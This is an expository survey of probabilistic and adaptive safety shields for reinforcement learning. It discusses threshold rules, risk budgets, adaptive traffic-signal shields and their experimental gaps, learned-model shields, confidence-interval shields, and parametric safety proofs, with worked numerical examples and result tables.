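An additive threshold limits the difference in risk between an action and the safest one. Here it changed nothing, and the agent's risk stayed at more than twice the limit. The relative threshold blocked every risky choice because the safest option had no risk, as it did in all the environments the researchers tested. The new shields kept within the limit and allowed more actions than the relative threshold did. But the additive threshold did better with an agent that moved at random in a drone-delivery model, where it happened to keep the risk at 0.052 and allowed 84% of actions, compared with 72% for the online construction.

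Heck and colleagues tested the type of threshold shield that Jansen and colleagues published in 2020. They did not test the Snake shield, which recomputes the risks over a short horizon during the game, so their figures don't show how much risk online shielding would have allowed. The additive result is still a reason for caution about the absolute thresholds in the later Snake experiments, because the additive and absolute rules are the same wherever the safest action has no risk.

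A shield can get around the impossibility proof if the agent reveals its plans. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build on the method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also guarantees a limit on the total risk. Their agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, it also declares how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these amounts must not exceed the current budget, and no state may get less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

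In the two-room example, the robot has a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which lets it press the fatal button only on the left, or it can do the reverse. It can't assign 1 to both, because the average would then be 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones, but the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. Their proof is compatible with the result of Heck and colleagues, whose shields use only the agent's past and current choice.

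## How does adaptive shielding cope when its model is wrong?

Re-estimating the model and rebuilding the shield from it greatly shortened waiting times in simulations of city traffic. But the shield treats every estimate as exact, even one based on a single observation. Later work allows for errors in the estimates but requires more data or stronger assumptions.

### A cost to keep low

Instead of keeping the controller out of unsafe states, the shield of Pranger and colleagues minimises a long-run average cost, which is the average cost per step over an unlimited run. The cost of each step is a weighted sum:

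γ · c₁ + (1 − γ) · c₂

Here c₁ is the performance cost, c₂ is the interference cost, which applies only when the shield changes the controller's command, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. In the main traffic experiments, γ is 0.5 and c₁ is the difference between the longest queue on the north-south road and the longest on the east-west road. If c₂ is 5, overruling the controller once adds the same cost as one step in which the queues differ by five cars. The shield therefore overrules the controller only when the predicted reduction in later costs is greater than that.

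A queue can occasionally grow very long even when the average is low, so bounding the average is a weaker kind of guarantee than limiting the probability of a collision.

### A finite model of a junction

A state of the traffic model consists of the four queue lengths and the controller's current command, which is green for north-south or green for east-west. The shield's action is to keep or change that command. The model then gives probabilities for the next queue lengths and the controller's next command. It treats the controller, however complicated, as another random part of the environment.

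Queues have no upper limit, so this model has infinitely many states. To make it finite, Pranger and colleagues set a cut-off for each road and treat any longer queue as if it were at the cut-off. With a cut-off of 3 on every road, there are 4⁴ × 2 = 512 states.

The merging can hide the problem the shield should solve. Suppose 5 cars are waiting in the north, 10 in the south, 3 in the east and 7 in the west. The performance cost is 10 − 7 = 3. If every cut-off is 3, the model records four queues of 3 and a cost of 0, so the junction looks balanced.

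### From an observation to a new shield

The method runs in a loop:

1. At each step, a monitor records the state, the shield's action and the state that followed.
2. For that state and action, the program multiplies the stored weight of every possible outcome by the forgetting factor, and then adds 1 to the weight of the outcome that occurred. The estimated probability of an outcome is its share of the total weight.
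3. At the end of each interval, the program raises the cut-off of any road whose queue exceeded it.
4. It rebuilds the finite model from the current estimates, adding together the probabilities of outcomes that the cut-offs merge.
5. The model checker Storm computes the policy with the lowest average cost, and this policy becomes the new shield.

Pranger and colleagues work through one update. Each of the four queues can grow by one car, shrink by one or stay the same, and the controller can issue either of two commands next, which gives 3⁴ × 2 = 162 possible outcomes. Each starts with a weight of 1, or a probability of about 0.006. After one observation, every weight is multiplied by the forgetting factor, 0.9, and the observed outcome gains 1, which brings its weight to 1.9. Its estimated probability rises to 1.9 / (161 × 0.9 + 1.9), or about 0.013, while the others stay near 0.006.

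That change is cautious, but the experiments used a forgetting factor of 0.3, which makes the estimates much more volatile. The total weight settles at 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43, whatever it was at the start. The latest observation contributes 1 of this, or about 70% of the estimate for its state and action, and the one before it contributes another 21%. In the example with 162 outcomes, the initial even spread would account for less than 8% of the estimate after six observations.

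Pranger and colleagues suggest monitoring the average queue lengths with a standard test for change, and computing a new shield only when the test detects a change. In their experiments, however, they updated the shield at fixed intervals.

### Three traffic simulations

The first simulation has a single crossing and lasts 6,000 one-second steps. The controller changes the lights on a fixed schedule. After 500 steps, the share of cars arriving on the east-to-west road rises to 65%. The program installs its first new shield at step 1,000 and another every 500 steps after that. Pranger and colleagues tried interference costs of 5, 7 and 9, and measured the total waiting time of all cars over the last 100 steps.

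Without a shield, waiting times rose after the shift and stayed high. All three shields eventually cut them by orders of magnitude. The shields with higher interference costs took longer to start intervening, because the model first had to distinguish between longer queues. By the end, all three performed equally well and intervened equally often.

The cut-offs explain much of the delay. With an interference cost of 5, the cut-off for the eastern queue rose from 3 to 11 by step 4,500. By the paper's definition, a cut-off should jump straight to the longest queue observed, but none of the reported cut-offs rose by more than one per update. The software may have raised them one car at a time, which would have slowed the shield's response.

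In the second simulation, the researchers closed a stretch of highway in a model of Helsinki from step 1,000 to step 6,000, which sent traffic through smaller roads. They put separate shields on six junctions, two on the highway and four on side roads. Waiting times across the network were again orders of magnitude lower than with the unshielded controllers. Each shield modelled only its own junction, so adding junctions takes little extra computation, but no shield accounts for the cars it sends to the next junction.

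In the third simulation, the shield gave priority to buses. The four numbers in each state were now the total waiting times of the buses on each road. As expected, buses waited less and traffic as a whole waited longer. This shows that a shield can add a goal to a controller built without that goal.

### Why frequent updates are affordable

An earlier method, published in 2019 by Guy Avni, Bloem and others, also traded performance against interference, but treated the controller as an opponent that might issue the worst possible commands. Computing that shield means solving a game between the two, with strategies for both sides. When the controller is a random part of the environment, only the shield's own policy is left to compute. Pranger and colleagues timed both for a junction with four roads:

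| Cut-off on every road | Game-based shield | Shield from an MDP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 s | 0.063 s |
| 6 | 14.3 s | 0.079 s |
| 9 | 632 s | 0.158 s |
| 10 | over 900 s | 0.224 s |
| 20 | over 900 s | 2.997 s |
| 30 | over 900 s | 15.481 s |

At a cut-off of 9, the new method is 4,000 times as fast. The old method would take 632 seconds, which is too long for a shield that has to adapt every 500 seconds. But the new method gives up a guarantee that holds for every controller, and its shield's average cost is optimal only if the controller behaves as the model predicts. The two kinds of shield performed equally well in the paper's comparison.

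### What the simulations did not compare

The simulations compare adaptive shielding with the controller with no shield, but not with a shield that is computed once and never updated. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from adapting and how much from having a shield that takes the queues into account.

There are reasons to doubt that the re-estimated probabilities caused most of the drop in waiting times. Pranger and colleagues found that changing the forgetting factor made little difference to waiting times, and that a larger factor, which means slower forgetting, brought them down slightly sooner. Data were also scarce. With the final cut-offs for an interference cost of 5, the model has 8,640 states and 17,280 combinations of state and action, but a run of 6,000 seconds gives at most 6,000 observations. If the software kept a separate estimate for every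 combination, as the paper describes, most of the estimates never changed. The higher cut-offs may have mattered more, and a fixed shield with high cut-offs from the start might have done nearly as well.

No experiment used a controller trained by reinforcement learning, although such controllers are the paper's main motivation. Deixelberger's master's thesis, *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding* (2021), which Bloem and Könighofer supervised, describes the software in detail but reports only the same three simulations. The software can include a learning agent, but the agent was "not active in the experiments". Deixelberger also writes that the Helsinki controllers came with the imported map and ran on fixed schedules. A fixed schedule cannot react to a traffic jam, so almost any method that responds to queue lengths should improve on it. The phases at the single crossing are 45 seconds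 long in the thesis but 20 in the paper.

### Estimates without a margin of error

The more basic problem is that the shield doesn't measure how reliable its estimates are. An estimated probability of 0.7 enters the model the same way whether it comes from one observation or thousands. The model checker then finds the best policy for those estimates, even if they are far from the true probabilities.

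The shield's estimates stay imprecise however long it runs, because it gives less weight to older observations. With a forgetting factor of 0.3, an estimate carries about as much information as two equally weighted observations. With 0.9, it carries as much as 19. Pranger and colleagues note that the estimates can't converge unless the factor approaches 1 over time, but a factor near 1 makes the shield slow to respond to a change. At a junction, a bad estimate adds some waiting time. For a shield meant to prevent collisions, the designers would need to know how wrong its estimates could be.

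### Learning the whole model

Pranger and colleagues assume that the structure of the model is known and estimate only its probabilities. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), by Tappler, Pranger, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, drops this assumption. The agent starts with a shield that allows every action. After every 1,000 training episodes, the program learns a new MDP from all the runs so far and computes a new shield from it.

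The learning algorithm first arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs share a branch as long as their actions and observations match. It then merges points in the tree if statistical tests find no difference between what follows them. The merged points become the states of the MDP, and the frequencies of the branches become its probabilities. The recorded observations contain only what matters for safety, which in the experiments was the type of ground under the agent and the directions of any neighbouring pits.

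The program also needs a rule for actions the agent has never tried. During training, it treats them as harmless, since the agent would otherwise never explore them, but the proposed final shield treats them as unsafe.

Tappler and colleagues tested this on 24 grid worlds with slippery squares, using three layouts in eight sizes each. The shield calculated safety over only the next two steps and allowed an action if the probability of staying safe was at least 95% of that for the safest action. This rule is laxer than the relative threshold in online shielding, because it permits a risk of up to 5% even when a perfectly safe action exists.

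The results varied with the layout. Where the direct path ran beside the pits, shielding made almost no difference in the three smallest worlds but helped in the larger ones. In the two largest, the unshielded agents did not reach the goal reliably even after 30,000 episodes. In a layout with walls, the shielded agents solved the largest world in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents failed to do so in 30,000. In a layout with slippery shortcuts, shielding made little difference at any size. The researchers kept the shields on during testing, so, as with Snake, the scores don't show how the agents would perform without them.

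This method has no guarantee for a finite amount of data, and the agent has to fall into some pits before the shield can learn about them. The program also keeps all its old runs, which suits an unknown environment better than a changing one, where outdated runs would keep influencing the model.

Other recent shields adapt in different ways. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga and colleagues (2022) also learn a model while the agent runs, but they assume the environment is deterministic. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair the shield's logical requirements when the environment breaks an assumption behind them.

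### Shielding against the worst plausible model

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimates a margin of error. Nils Jansen was also an author of the adaptive shielding paper. Their method replaces each estimated probability with an interval that reaches a distance η to either side:

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

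N is the number of times that action occurs in that state in the data. δ_T, the accepted chance of error for one transition, is the accepted chance of error for the whole model divided by the number of possible transitions.

For example, suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the accepted overall error is 10%, so that δ_T is 0.0001. With 100 observations of an action, the interval extends 0.22 to either side of the estimate, which is too wide to be much use. With 10,000, it extends 0.022. If the estimated probability of a crash is 0.05, the shield uses the upper end of the interval, 0.072, and would block the action at a threshold of 0.07. With 40,000 observations, the upper end falls to 0.061, and the shield would allow the action.

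The shield makes this calculation for the whole model. For each action, it finds the highest probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the true probabilities are the least favourable within their intervals. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, every action the shield allows actually meets the safety threshold, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Like the shields in the previous section, this one does not account for past risk.

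The proof assumes that the designers know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. Where no action does, the program used in the experiments allows the safest action and any that come close to it, and the guarantee no longer holds. The experiments also differ slightly from the theory. The formula for η applies to observed frequencies, but the program centres its intervals on estimates that a prior pulls towards equal probabilities, which can matter when there is little data.

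In four test environments, the shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones when data were scarce, and about equally well when data were plentiful. In the largest environment, a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a better average score than the unshielded runs did overall, for every amount of data. More data sometimes made the shielded starting policy worse, because the wide intervals had provided an extra safety margin, and narrower ones let more actions pass the same threshold.

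This method works from a fixed set of data, and the paper leaves its use in a running system to future work. That step could be hard for the traffic model, which has about 2.8 million possible transitions, so an interval of ±0.1 at 90% confidence would take around 900 observations of each state and action. At one observation per second, collecting them would take half a year, even if every combination came up equally often. The formula also assumes that the true probabilities stay the same while the data accumulate, but an accident on the highway would change them. A model with fewer unknowns, such as one arrival rate per road, would need far less data.

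### Proofs that hold while the shield adapts

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. Experts write down the equations that govern the system and leave a few quantities unknown. Before the system runs, they prove that the shield is safe for all values of the unknowns within certain bounds. While the system runs, the shield only has to tighten those bounds.

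In one of their examples, a train must stop before a given point, but its exact braking strength is unknown. The shield lets the train accelerate only if, after accelerating until the next check, it could still stop in time with the weakest braking the bounds allow. A train with speed v and braking rate b needs v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 m/s², it needs 400 metres. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8 m/s², the distance drops to 250 metres, and the train can keep its speed for longer.

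Measurements contain noise, so each tightened bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield starts with a safety budget, for example one in a million, and every update that relies on noisy measurements uses up part of it. When the budget is gone, the bounds stay as they are. Feng and colleagues prove that if the environment fits the model, the system stays safe for the entire run with probability at least 1 minus the budget. A threshold on each separate decision does not give this guarantee. To keep the statistics valid, the program must choose which measurements to combine before reading their values, and must not reuse a measurement in a later update.

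Their experiments include the comparison missing from the traffic simulations, a shield that never updates its bounds:

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a fixed shield | Reward with an adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
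| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No crashes occurred with either kind of shield, during or after training. Adapting the shield raised the reward in every task, and the robot could not find the bridge without it. Shielding added at most 15% to the training time.

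The guarantee depends on the experts' equations and their description of the noise. Bounds on a constant such as braking strength can only get tighter, so if the brakes wore out during the journey, the shield would keep using a bound that no longer held. Designers can allow for a change if they know in advance how fast it can happen. In a version with an unknown slope, they assume a maximum rate at which the slope can vary along the track, and the shield loosens its bound as the train moves away from the last measurement. Traffic can change abruptly after an accident, with no maximum rate known in advance.
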